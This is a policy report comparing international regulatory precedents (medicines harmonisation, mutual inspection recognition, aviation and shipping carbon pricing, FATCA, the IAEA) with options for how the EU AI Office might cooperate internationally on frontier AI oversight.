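Regulators in different countries used to require different tests for the same medicine, so companies that sold worldwide sometimes repeated clinical trials just because one government wanted them done another way. In April 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met in Brussels to plan what became the International Conference on Harmonisation, or ICH (Pharmaceutical Technology). EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)* credits the European Commission with taking the initiative.

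The EU had more to offer on medicines than on bank capital. It had spent years harmonising its members' medicines rules for the single market, which showed that harmonisation was feasible. According to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, the ICH's early guidelines on safety, efficacy and quality reflected European standards. This is probably the best example among the report's precedents of a regional arrangement growing into an international one through agreement among regulators.

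A guideline goes through five steps:

1. The members choose a topic, and experts from regulators and industry draft a technical document.
2. The members endorse the document, and the regulators turn it into a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator consults at home, and the experts revise the draft in response.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

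The last step differs from place to place. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency adopts the guideline; in Japan, the health ministry issues a notice; in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes it as guidance. American guidance isn't strictly binding, but a company that ignores it has to convince the FDA that its own method is as good.

The guidelines work partly because they are specific. Under one of the earliest, on how medicines deteriorate, companies store samples at 40°C and 75% humidity for six months and run a longer test in milder conditions. A company can run the tests once and send the same results to all three regions. By its thirtieth anniversary the organisation had published nearly 70 guidelines, according to ICH (2021).

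Drug companies had a lot of power in the early ICH. Their associations had as many votes as the regulators and could chair the groups that wrote the standards, and an industry federation housed and funded the ICH. This brought in expertise that regulators lacked, but it also let companies help decide what evidence they would have to produce. Since a 2015 reform, only the regulators have adopted guidelines.

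The same reform opened the ICH to the rest of the world. The founders had kept the group small for 25 years while they wrote most of the rules. The ICH became a non-profit body under Swiss law that October (IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*), and 14 new observers joined in 2016 (RAPS's *ICH adds 14 new observers*). China's regulator became a member in 2017. Tufts University's *International Council for Harmonization of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* lists 21 members and 36 observers. To become a full member and get a vote, a regulator must first put three basic guidelines into effect, on stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials.

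### Twenty-one years to trust a factory inspection

Regulators find it much easier to share a guideline than to rely on another country's inspectors. In 1998, the EU and the United States agreed to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories. Both sides already checked for much the same things, such as clean equipment and consistent batches, so duplicate visits wasted inspectors' time. The agreement gave them three years to confirm their systems were equivalent. The FDA never reached that conclusion, and this part of the deal lapsed in practice.

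They tried again in 2014, and American officials observed as European inspectorates audited one another. A new agreement followed in 2017. The EU accepted the FDA as a whole, but the FDA assessed each member state's inspectorate separately. It recognised eight in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019. The two sides also had to arrange for the FDA to share trade secrets in inspection reports, because European officials couldn't rely on reports with the important parts blacked out.

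The AI Office would have an advantage in such a negotiation. It alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a foreign regulator would have one European body to assess instead of 27. The AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. But factory inspectors still needed 21 years, even though in 1998 they had decades of experience and broadly similar rules, and nobody has comparable experience of inspecting frontier models.

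### Testing models together

The international network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing AI has to the early Basel Committee. Governments agreed to create it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were the EU (represented by the AI Office), Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

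The network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, was a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. American, British and Singaporean testers examined the model's academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it made up facts when summarising text. They found that small differences in how they ran the tests could change the results.

Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, and the EU took part. The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages, including French and Telugu, to see whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information or give in to attempts to trick them. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The reliability of the scoring varied too, since an AI model acting as judge didn't always agree with human reviewers. The participants concluded that they needed better translations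 and clearer instructions for the reviewers.

A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The EU took part again. The participants chose to focus more on how to test agents than on how well the agents did.

These results are useful but modest. Like the five tiers of capital from 1983, they help officials understand why their measurements differ but don't set a minimum for anyone. The exercises also used models that were already public, so they didn't show whether the institutes could agree on a verdict about a new model while its developer was waiting to release it.

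In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, and measurement is sensible work for the group. But the change also takes the network a little further from deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

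The AI Office can compel a developer to give it access to a model, while most of the network's other members depend on companies' cooperation. If the Office used the network's methods in its own evaluations, methods that began as a voluntary exercise would have legal consequences in Europe, and developers would have a reason to take them seriously everywhere.

### Twelve partners and a declaration

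The EU also works with governments one at a time. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026), written for the Central European think tank CEIAS, maps the EU's AI cooperation with twelve partners. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada have Digital Partnerships with the EU that cover AI. India discusses AI with the EU in a Trade and Technology Council, and the United Arab Emirates is negotiating a broader agreement that includes AI. The other six partners are the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Taiwan, Malaysia and Israel.

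Much of the cooperation that Blablová and colleagues found consists of data centres, research laboratories, training programmes and investment, and has little to do with regulation. It often makes Europe more dependent on its partners. American investors provide the largest share of foreign money for Europe's new AI data centres, and nearly every project uses chips from the American company Nvidia. Member states also make their own deals, and France, Germany and Poland are the most active.

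The most important regulatory channel, the EU's Trade and Technology Council with the United States, is no longer active, though the Commission said in April 2026 that it was discussing a new dialogue on digital technologies with Washington. No partnership in the study's summary commits a partner to recognise the AI Office's evaluations or to keep a model off its market because the EU has done so.

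On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed a more ambitious text in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The European Commission, the United States, China, Google and Meta are not among the signatories.

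The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Publishing the results is the most practical part, since a regulator can't reuse a foreign test without knowing how the testers ran it.

The developers committed to having ways of shutting down models under their control "including during training and internal use", which the AI Office cannot easily require because the AI Act barely applies at that stage. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, since it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the signatories only recognised the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The Declaration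 contains no deadlines or penalties.

It also doesn't mention the AI Act or the Code of Practice, although it cites the G7's Hiroshima process, company commitments made in Seoul and a meeting of the UN Security Council. At least five of the nine companies had already signed the Code, and three of the nine states that signed the promises are bound by the Act. The Commission's absence therefore looks like a missed opportunity, because it is the only European body that can enforce anything like these promises against a frontier developer. The Bank of England's deal in 1987 showed that member states can shape international rules without waiting for Brussels, though nothing suggests that France and the others were trying to undermine the Act.

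Smaller agreements are still appearing. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing AI, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal obligations. But Norway is adopting the AI Act, so its officials could use British testing methods when they apply European rules.

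### What the bank regulators had

AI mainly lacks a second large market whose regulator is willing to close it to outsiders. In 1987 an international bank could perhaps have survived losing access to London or New York, but not to both. The EU has no such partner. The US government is the obvious candidate, but it opposes strict rules. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and South Korea's fines are tiny. Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes, but it can't keep a model off the market.

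A threat to close the European market is also less believable than the one that worried Japanese bankers. If New York had turned them away, American banks would gladly have taken over their customers. If the EU shut out the leading American developers, Mistral couldn't fully replace them, and European companies would lose tools that their competitors elsewhere still had. This dependence gives Washington more leverage over the EU than the EU has over it, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 showed.

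Banks also had a commercial reason to be based in a well-regulated country, because other banks were wary of lending to those that weren't. A company choosing an AI model mostly cares about quality and price. Some customers, such as hospitals, may prefer a model that a strict regulator has examined, but a hacker would prefer one that hasn't been examined. In this respect AI may be closer to another of Simmons's cases, money laundering. Dirty money does harm far from the bank that accepts it, and a country with lax rules can profit by attracting it. Few governments copied American rules voluntarily, so in 1989 rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews its members' laws and publicly names countries that don't cooperate. If AI follows this pattern, a good European example won't be enough, and a group of governments will have to pressure the countries that tolerate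 dangerous models.

Bank regulators could also reduce their agreement to one ratio. The AI Act's computing threshold is a clear number, but it is a poor measure of how safe a model is. If a safety score served the same purpose as the 8% ratio, developers would quickly start improving the score instead of the model, which is the problem Oatley described. Revising the score internationally could be very slow. The Basel Committee took almost six years to prepare its second accord, which it published in 2004. Oatley proposed instead that countries agree on broad objectives, write their own detailed rules, and have an international process review those rules. That seems better suited to AI, where any fixed test may be obsolete within a year.

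California, which already requires incident reports from frontier developers, is the most plausible partner for a small first agreement. The US Constitution bars states from signing treaties, but California's officials could agree informally with the AI Office on a common incident form. Developers would have less paperwork, and each regulator could more easily spot a problem the other had seen first.

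## Acting alone to force a global rule: airlines, shipping and tax

A government that can't persuade others to agree on a rule can apply its own rule to their companies and offer to withdraw it once a global one exists. The EU did this to foreign airlines in 2012. Four years later the UN's aviation body adopted a global scheme for airlines' carbon emissions, though a much weaker one than the EU's. Similar pressure helped produce a strict global rule on oil tankers, but it has not yet produced a carbon price for ships. An American law on foreign bank accounts led to a worldwide system for sharing tax information, but the United States didn't join it.

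### How the threat works

Suppose a global carbon rule would cost a country's airlines €30 million a year. If the alternative is no rule, the country saves that money by blocking an agreement. Now suppose the EU charges the same airlines €100 million a year and promises to stop once there is a global rule. Blocking the agreement now costs the country €70 million a year more than accepting it.

The government still has no reason to accept a global rule that costs more than €100 million, and it will bargain for one that costs far less. It can also try to make the EU drop its charge, for example by threatening to cancel aircraft orders. If that works, the government's airlines pay nothing. The result depends on whether the EU can put up with retaliation longer than other countries can put up with the charge.

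### Foreign flights in the European carbon market

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) sets a falling limit on the total emissions of the industries it covers. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can buy allowances from one another. In 2008 the EU decided to include all flights to and from its airports, starting in January 2012. The rule counted the whole journey, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London needed allowances for emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic.

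The 2008 law also allowed the EU to exempt flights to Europe from any country that took its own measures to cut those flights' emissions. If governments agreed on a global measure, the Commission had to consider whether to change the European one.

American airlines and their trade association challenged the law in a British court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. They argued that the EU was regulating foreign airspace and imposing a fuel tax that international agreements prohibited. In December 2011 the Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the EU was regulating only aircraft that used its airports, and could set conditions for using them that took account of emissions elsewhere. It also found that requiring airlines to hold tradable allowances was not a fuel tax. The same reasoning would probably help the Commission defend the AI Act, whose conditions for selling a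 model in Europe also affect how a company develops it abroad.

Foreign governments took little notice of the ruling. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from joining the scheme without government permission, and Airbus said that China was holding up orders for dozens of its aircraft. More than twenty countries met in Moscow that month and listed possible countermeasures. Little money was at stake, because airlines got most of their allowances free and the carbon price was below €10 a tonne. The governments seem to have objected mainly to the EU charging for emissions outside its territory.

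The US Congress's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012) required the Secretary of Transportation to prohibit American airlines from taking part in the scheme. According to LegiScan's *US SB1956*, the Secretary first had to hold a public hearing and find that a ban was in the public interest. The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2012), also instructed American officials to pursue "a worldwide approach to address aircraft emissions", which the EU said it wanted too.

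The EU had already given way when the bill became law on 27 November. On 9 November the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, had started high-level talks on a global programme. Three days later the EU paused its rule for flights to and from other continents, as the Environmental Defense Fund described in *U.S. House passes superfluous bill* (2012). The EU called this "stopping the clock" and kept charging for flights within Europe.

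### What the airlines got instead

The EU had warned that the full rule would return if ICAO failed to make progress. In 2013 ICAO agreed only to design a scheme by 2016, and the EU extended the pause anyway. In 2016 ICAO adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), under which airlines pay for climate projects elsewhere to compensate for some of their emissions.

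The table compares the two schemes as of 2026. Most of the figures come from *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026), written for the German think tank SWP.

| | European carbon market | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Within the European Economic Area, and from there to Britain and Switzerland | International flights between participating countries |
| Emissions covered | About 64 million tonnes a year on flights within Europe | Flights producing about 60% of international aviation emissions |
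| What airlines pay for | Every tonne | Emissions above 85% of the 2019 level |
| Limit on total emissions | Falls every year | None |
| Price per tonne | €66–93 | $10–22 |

CORSIA is cheaper than the European scheme because each credit costs less and airlines need far fewer of them. If the airlines in CORSIA emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and emit 110 million now, the threshold is 85 million, so they must offset 25 million tonnes, or about 23% of current emissions. A flight that emits 100 tonnes would then need 23 credits, which cost about $370 at $16 each. Under the European scheme the same flight would need 100 allowances, which cost €8,000 at €80 each, more than twenty times as much.

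Cheap credits also give airlines less reason to change how they operate. Brazzola pointed out that offsetting is always cheaper than switching to cleaner fuel. The campaign group T&E argued in *Flying blind* that most of the available credits didn't represent real emissions cuts, and that neither the United States nor China had put CORSIA into national law. Airlines won't have to hand in their first credits until 2028, sixteen years after the EU first tried to charge them for long-haul flights.

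CORSIA's coverage should improve in 2027, when participation becomes mandatory for most countries with large airlines. But the scheme excludes flights to or from countries that don't take part, which so far have included China, India, Brazil and Russia.

The European threat probably started the negotiations. In *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*, the Environmental Defense Fund called the ETS the one thing that had moved ICAO "after 15 years of inaction". The group strongly supported the European scheme, but the timing in November 2012 is hard to explain otherwise. The threat was less effective at securing a strict result. The EU suspended the long-haul charge almost four years before CORSIA existed and kept renewing the suspension, so other governments had less and less reason to expect the charge to return.

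Brazzola reported that airlines regarded CORSIA as inadequate until recently but now want to strengthen it, apparently to keep long-haul flights out of the European carbon market. An industry can benefit from a weak global scheme if it can use that scheme to argue against a strict regional one.

### The EU reviews CORSIA

The latest suspension expires on 31 December 2026. EU law required the Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026. If the scheme fell short of the Paris climate agreement's goals, or if participating countries accounted for less than 70% of international aviation emissions, the Commission had to propose extending the carbon market. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*, the proposal was to include departing flights "as appropriate", which left the Commission some discretion.

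On 17 July 2026 the Commission concluded that CORSIA had failed both tests. But the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers only departures to airports within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's centre, measured from Frankfurt airport, and only from 2029. That area includes Istanbul and Dubai but not New York or Beijing. Arriving flights stay exempt, apart from private jets. Within that area, the proposal also exempts many of the poorest countries, small island states, and routes that emit less than 15,000 tonnes a year, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026).

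The Commission said it chose the distance because passengers on these routes could most easily avoid the charge by changing planes at a hub outside Europe. Politics clearly mattered too. Lecca reported in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (2026) that the Commission had considered covering all departures until it met opposition. Brazzola observed that the boundary excludes routes to the United States and China, where a dispute would be most damaging. A campaigner quoted by GreenAir News said the Commission had "given in to bullies".

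Brazzola estimated that covering all departures would have added roughly 80 million tonnes of emissions a year to the European market. T&E put the figure for the Commission's version at 21 million, about a quarter as much. In *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights*, T&E also estimated that leaving out the longer flights would cost the EU about €4.2 billion in revenue.

The smaller proposal still didn't satisfy its opponents. ICAO (2026) said it would undermine the only global measure and create duplicate rules. The US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned", although the proposal leaves out all commercial flights to the United States. *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia and Qatar objected at ICAO in November.

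The Commission had tried to answer the complaint about double charging by proposing to let airlines deduct the cost of CORSIA credits from what they owe in Europe. It also promised another review in 2032. If CORSIA is then "ambitious, efficient and successful", the European scheme will again cover only flights within Europe and to a few neighbours.

The threat is vaguer than the promise. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) says only that the Commission "may consider" covering all departures if CORSIA still falls short. The draft law's recitals on CORSIA mention the reduction but not this extension. Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal, and the EU institutions aim to reach agreement in early 2027.

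### Tankers after two oil spills

The EU got a much stricter result on oil tankers. In December 1999 the *Erika*, an ageing tanker, broke apart off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It had a single hull, with only one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping body, had agreed in 1992 to phase out single-hull tankers, but slowly. The United States had forced that agreement by requiring double hulls in its own waters after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

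The Commission proposed a faster European phase-out in 2000, and IMO members agreed on a new global timetable in April 2001. Then the *Prestige*, another old single-hull tanker, sank off Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes. The EU responded in October 2003 with a stricter rule that immediately banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from EU ports and brought forward the final date for most other single-hull tankers to 2010.

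About six weeks later the IMO adopted much the same timetable. Its version let some governments keep certain ships in service until 2015, but also let port states turn those ships away, so the EU could enforce its own date without breaking the global rule.

Tanker owners had little hope of waiting the EU out. A ship that could no longer visit Europe, and would soon lose access to American ports too, was worth much less. Other countries had reason to worry that Europe's unwanted tankers would end up in their waters. No large country had a major national industry to protect from the rule. The IMO was already phasing out these ships, so its members mostly had to agree on new dates.

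### A carbon price for ships

The EU has used a similar approach on ships' carbon emissions, with much less success so far. Since 2024 it has required shipping companies to buy allowances for all emissions from voyages between European ports and half the emissions from voyages to or from other continents. The law again included an offer and a threat. The Commission must review the European carbon price if the IMO adopts a global one, and must consider charging for more than half of the intercontinental emissions if the IMO hasn't done so by 2028.

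An agreement seemed close in April 2025, when the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. It would have set two limits on how much greenhouse gas a ship could emit per unit of energy. Ships would have had to pay for emissions above the stricter limit, at a higher price for any above the looser one. Much of the money would have helped poorer countries adopt cleaner shipping.

The United States then threatened countries that supported the framework with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. In October 2025 IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adopting the framework for a year. It survived another round of talks largely intact in September 2026, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). But *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reported that by late November several delegations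 were arguing that the IMO's air pollution rules couldn't include any compulsory payments.

The IMO ended its meeting on 4 December 2026 without a vote. Its members agreed instead on the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that, unlike the framework, the outline starts with one limit, which would split into two at an unspecified date. It also lets companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund, so they might profit from their penalty. The rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030, Gao (2026) reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*.

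Most countries, including China and Brazil, still supported the framework. The main opponents were the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, and the European charge gave them little reason to compromise. The United States has a small merchant fleet, so American companies pay relatively little of that charge. A global price could raise the cost of American trade on every route and reduce demand for oil. The global rule would probably cost these governments more than the regional one, so an offer to replace the regional charge with a global one is worth little to them.

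### American bank accounts abroad

The United States had far more leverage when it went after tax evasion. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA), foreign banks must report their American customers' accounts to the US tax authorities. A bank that refuses loses 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States, such as interest and dividends. A Swiss bank that earned $40 million a year in interest on American bonds would lose $12 million of it by refusing, even if it had only a handful of American customers.

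Banks couldn't simply give up American investments, but many would have broken privacy or secrecy laws at home by reporting their customers. In 2012 the United States and five large European countries agreed that banks would instead report to their own governments, which would pass the information to Washington. More than a hundred jurisdictions eventually made FATCA agreements.

Other governments then realized they could get the same information about their own taxpayers. Their banks were already building systems to identify foreign customers, and finance ministries badly needed revenue after the financial crisis. In 2013 the five European countries announced a pilot exchange among themselves, modeled on FATCA, and the G20 backed automatic exchange as a global standard. The OECD published its Common Reporting Standard in 2014. Countries began exchanging data under it in 2017, and more than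 a hundred now take part.

EU law helped the idea spread. Under a 2011 directive, a member state that offered a non-EU country closer tax cooperation had to offer the same to other member states that asked. Luxembourg and Austria had long resisted automatic exchange within the EU, but once they agreed to send data to the United States, they had much weaker grounds for refusing to do the same for France or Germany.

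The Common Reporting Standard covers more people than FATCA, because each country receives information about its own tax residents. But it has no equivalent of FATCA's 30% penalty, and participating governments rely on their own laws, peer reviews and the threat of blacklisting to enforce it.

The United States stayed out because it already got the information it wanted through FATCA. It sends back less information than it receives, and its agreements generally don't require American banks to report account balances or the people behind foreign-owned companies. Someone hiding money from the French tax authorities may therefore find the United States more convenient than Switzerland. Other governments have complained about this for years, but none can threaten American banks with a penalty as severe as the loss of dollar income.

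### Four outcomes compared

| | Leverage | Retaliation | Strictness of the global rule | Did the first mover join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline emissions | Access to EU airports | Bans on taking part; threats to Airbus orders | Much weaker than the EU's | Yes, but it kept its own scheme for flights within Europe |
| Single-hull tankers | Access to EU ports | Little | Close to the EU's | Yes |
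| Ship emissions | Access to EU ports | American threats against supporters of the global rule | None adopted so far | The EU supports one |
| Bank accounts | 30% of payments from the United States | Little, despite many complaints | Wider coverage, milder penalties | No |

The EU used access to its territory in three of the cases and got three different results, so the size of its market doesn't explain the differences. It succeeded with tankers in large part because it faced no powerful opponent. The airline charge fell on Chinese and American carriers whose governments were willing to fight for them, and in shipping the United States threatened the EU's potential allies as well.

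FATCA led to a global system without any offer to withdraw it. The US Congress wanted information about American taxpayers and had little interest in creating such a system. Other countries built it because FATCA had already forced their banks to do much of the work.

An offer to withdraw its own rule gives the first mover a reason to accept a global rule, but also encourages it to accept a weak one. The EU has conceded more to CORSIA than it needed to, and its 2026 proposal would partly correct this. Airlines would deduct their CORSIA costs from their European bill, so a weak global scheme would reduce that bill but not eliminate it.

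### What the AI Office could offer to withdraw

The AI Act has no clause that suspends or reduces its duties if governments reach an international agreement. An agreement that the EU joined could still override parts of the Act, because such agreements take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, as the Court of Justice repeated in the airline case. But other governments can't tell from this general principle what they would get in return for agreeing.

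The AI Office couldn't promise them much on its own. Only the European Parliament and the member states can change the Act's duties, on a proposal from the Commission. But the Commission has some choice over how it enforces those duties. The Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model but doesn't require it to, so it could announce that it would normally rely on an agreed international evaluation and order its own only if it had specific doubts. The developer would still have to meet its duties under the Act.

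This could appeal to the United States, because American officials may dislike European investigators examining their country's most valuable software and might prefer a joint team that included their own experts. Developers would save time and have to show their secrets to fewer people.

Such an offer might lead to shared testing, but it probably wouldn't persuade Washington to accept a binding global rule. Complying with the AI Act costs the leading developers little compared with their revenue, and most have signed the Code of Practice. A global agreement with inspections could restrict what they do in their own labs and what the American government does with their models. As with the carbon price for ships, Washington would give up more than it gained.

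The EU could try to raise the pressure by making its own rules more expensive for foreign developers, but the Act limits this too. For example, the Commission can adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk only to keep up with technology, and using it as a bargaining tool would invite a legal challenge. Harsher rules would also increase American opposition and the risk that European companies lose access to models they need.

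The compromise in the 2026 airline proposal wouldn't work for AI either. A carbon market that leaves out flights to New York and Beijing still covers flights to Istanbul and Dubai, but if the AI Office exempted American and Chinese developers to avoid a dispute, it would have very few frontier models left to supervise.

If the EU adds an international clause to the AI Act, it would be safer to deduct what an international agreement covers from developers' duties than to suspend those duties. Suppose governments agreed on a good test for whether a model can carry out cyberattacks but on nothing about manipulation. The Commission could count the international test towards a developer's duty to evaluate its model and still require separate work on manipulation. Developers would duplicate less work, and Europeans wouldn't lose protection in areas the agreement left out.

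The clause would also need a condition like the 70% test for CORSIA, based on the share of frontier developers the agreement covers. An agreement between just the United States, China and the EU would cover almost all of them.

Without any new clause, the AI Office could still try to repeat what happened after FATCA. Once developers have prepared the safety and incident reports the Office requires, they could send similar ones to Canada or Japan with little extra work. Those governments would need their own legal power to demand the reports, or a voluntary arrangement with the developers, but the EU wouldn't have to threaten anyone or give up any of its rules.

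## The IAEA: how it was built, how it inspects, and whether AI could have one

The shared rules on banks, medicines and tax leave each government to check its own companies, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna sends its own inspectors into countries' nuclear plants. People who want an international inspectorate for AI often cite it as their model. Its inspections grew largely out of rights that the United States had already obtained, one country at a time, by supplying reactors and fuel. The EU has inspection rights over AI models because it is a customer for them rather than a supplier.

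### From a speech to a statute

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a 1956 briefing for American diplomats, notes that Eisenhower didn't explicitly mention safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to stop material being diverted to weapons. He presented it as an advantage that the plan could start before countries had agreed on worldwide inspection.

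The Soviet Union first wanted a promise never to use nuclear weapons. It also objected that power reactors produce material for bombs, so spreading reactors would spread the means to make weapons. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to tell Secretary of State Dulles that the Soviet foreign minister understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how Washington would prevent this spread, the Americans could reply only that "ways could be found". The story appears in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Fischer, 1997), which the agency itself published. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there for more than twenty years.

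In May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would go ahead with the agency anyway. Early the next year it began drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Belgium, and Portugal joined later. Most of these countries were included because they produced uranium. The eight planned to set up the agency first and invite everyone else afterwards, much as the American and British bank regulators did in 1987.

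The Soviet Union changed its mind in July 1955 and offered the agency 50 kg of uranium-235. It joined the drafting group in February 1956 with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the twelve countries finished their text in eight weeks. That autumn 82 states met in New York to review it. Any amendment needed a two-thirds majority, so most of the draft survived. The conference approved the statute on 23 October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the negotiations were most significant for having succeeded at all, given how little the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on elsewhere.

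India fought hardest against strict safeguards. Its chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that the agency's power to take custody of surplus plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they helped. The 23 were the planned Board of Governors, which now has 35 members and far more power than the agency's annual conference of all member countries. India also devised the formula for choosing the Board. The formula reserves seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, both worldwide and in each region, and the conference elects the rest.

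Thailand proposed an amendment to let states ask the IAEA to inspect their own nuclear activities. It passed, although some delegates thought it naive to expect any sensible government to ask for inspectors. The amendment later gave the agency a legal basis for most of its inspections, and Japan's safeguards agreement is among those that cite it.

### How American inspection rights passed to the agency

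The nuclear bank never really operated. Many members of the US Congress preferred to supply other countries directly so they could decide who received the material. The first agreement under this policy was with Turkey in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. American inspectors could check what the recipients did with their supplies, but under most of the agreements the IAEA was expected to take over these checks eventually.

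At first the agency had no inspection system. The Soviet Union and India opposed one, and the United States had agreed in 1958 to let Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, inspect its own members. Canada and Japan broke the deadlock by asking the agency to inspect a Japanese research reactor that used Canadian uranium, and the Board approved this in January 1959. Negotiating every case separately would have been very slow, so in January 1961 the Board adopted general rules for small reactors. The United States had meanwhile offered four of its own reactors for inspection, according to the *Report of the United States to the Fourth Regular Session* of the agency's conference.

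In June 1963 the Soviet Union suddenly began supporting safeguards. Fischer thought it did so mainly because it worried about West Germany's growing nuclear industry, though relations with Washington had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis. The Board could then extend the rules to reactors of any size, and later to plants that make nuclear fuel or extract plutonium from it.

That September the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed an agreement on transferring inspections to the agency. The IAEA would keep an inventory of the American equipment and material in Japan. The United States suspended its own inspection rights over each item on the inventory, but those rights would revive if the item left the list ("The World and Japan" Database, 1963). Britain, Japan's other main supplier, also agreed to have the IAEA administer its safeguards there ("The World and Japan" Database, 1967).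 According to a hearing of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the United States and six other countries amended their agreements in a single year to allow similar transfers.

Fischer reports that all of America's partners except Japan at first objected strenuously to the change. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, while an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. They gave in because their agreements were coming up for amendment and they still depended on American nuclear supplies.

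By June 1970 the agency had safeguards agreements with 32 states covering 82 plants, most of them research reactors. Its safeguards budget had risen from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.3 million.

### Wider powers after the treaty and after Iraq

Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in March 1970, IAEA inspectors tracked only particular reactors and shipments. Under the treaty, every member without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use.

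A committee of 48 states worked out the new rules in under nine months. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted inspectors to have wide access. Japan and the non-nuclear members of Euratom, whose own plants the agency would inspect, wanted narrower limits. They agreed that on routine visits inspectors would check the material each state had declared at "strategic points" chosen in advance. The agency could ask for a special inspection if it needed to see more.

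Inspecting only the buildings and material that a country declared left a large gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings at a site they had been visiting regularly.

| Rules | What they cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| First system, 1961 | Reactors with a thermal power below 100 megawatts | Only items a state or its supplier has submitted |
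| Extensions, 1964 to 1968 | Reactors of any size, and plants that make or reprocess fuel | The same |
| Agreements under the NPT, from 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use in states without nuclear weapons | Routine visits focus on declared material |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Also research, equipment exports and other buildings on nuclear sites | Each state decides whether to accept it |

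The Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a wall, that may contain traces of undeclared work. The NPT doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept any inspections, though all five have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection.

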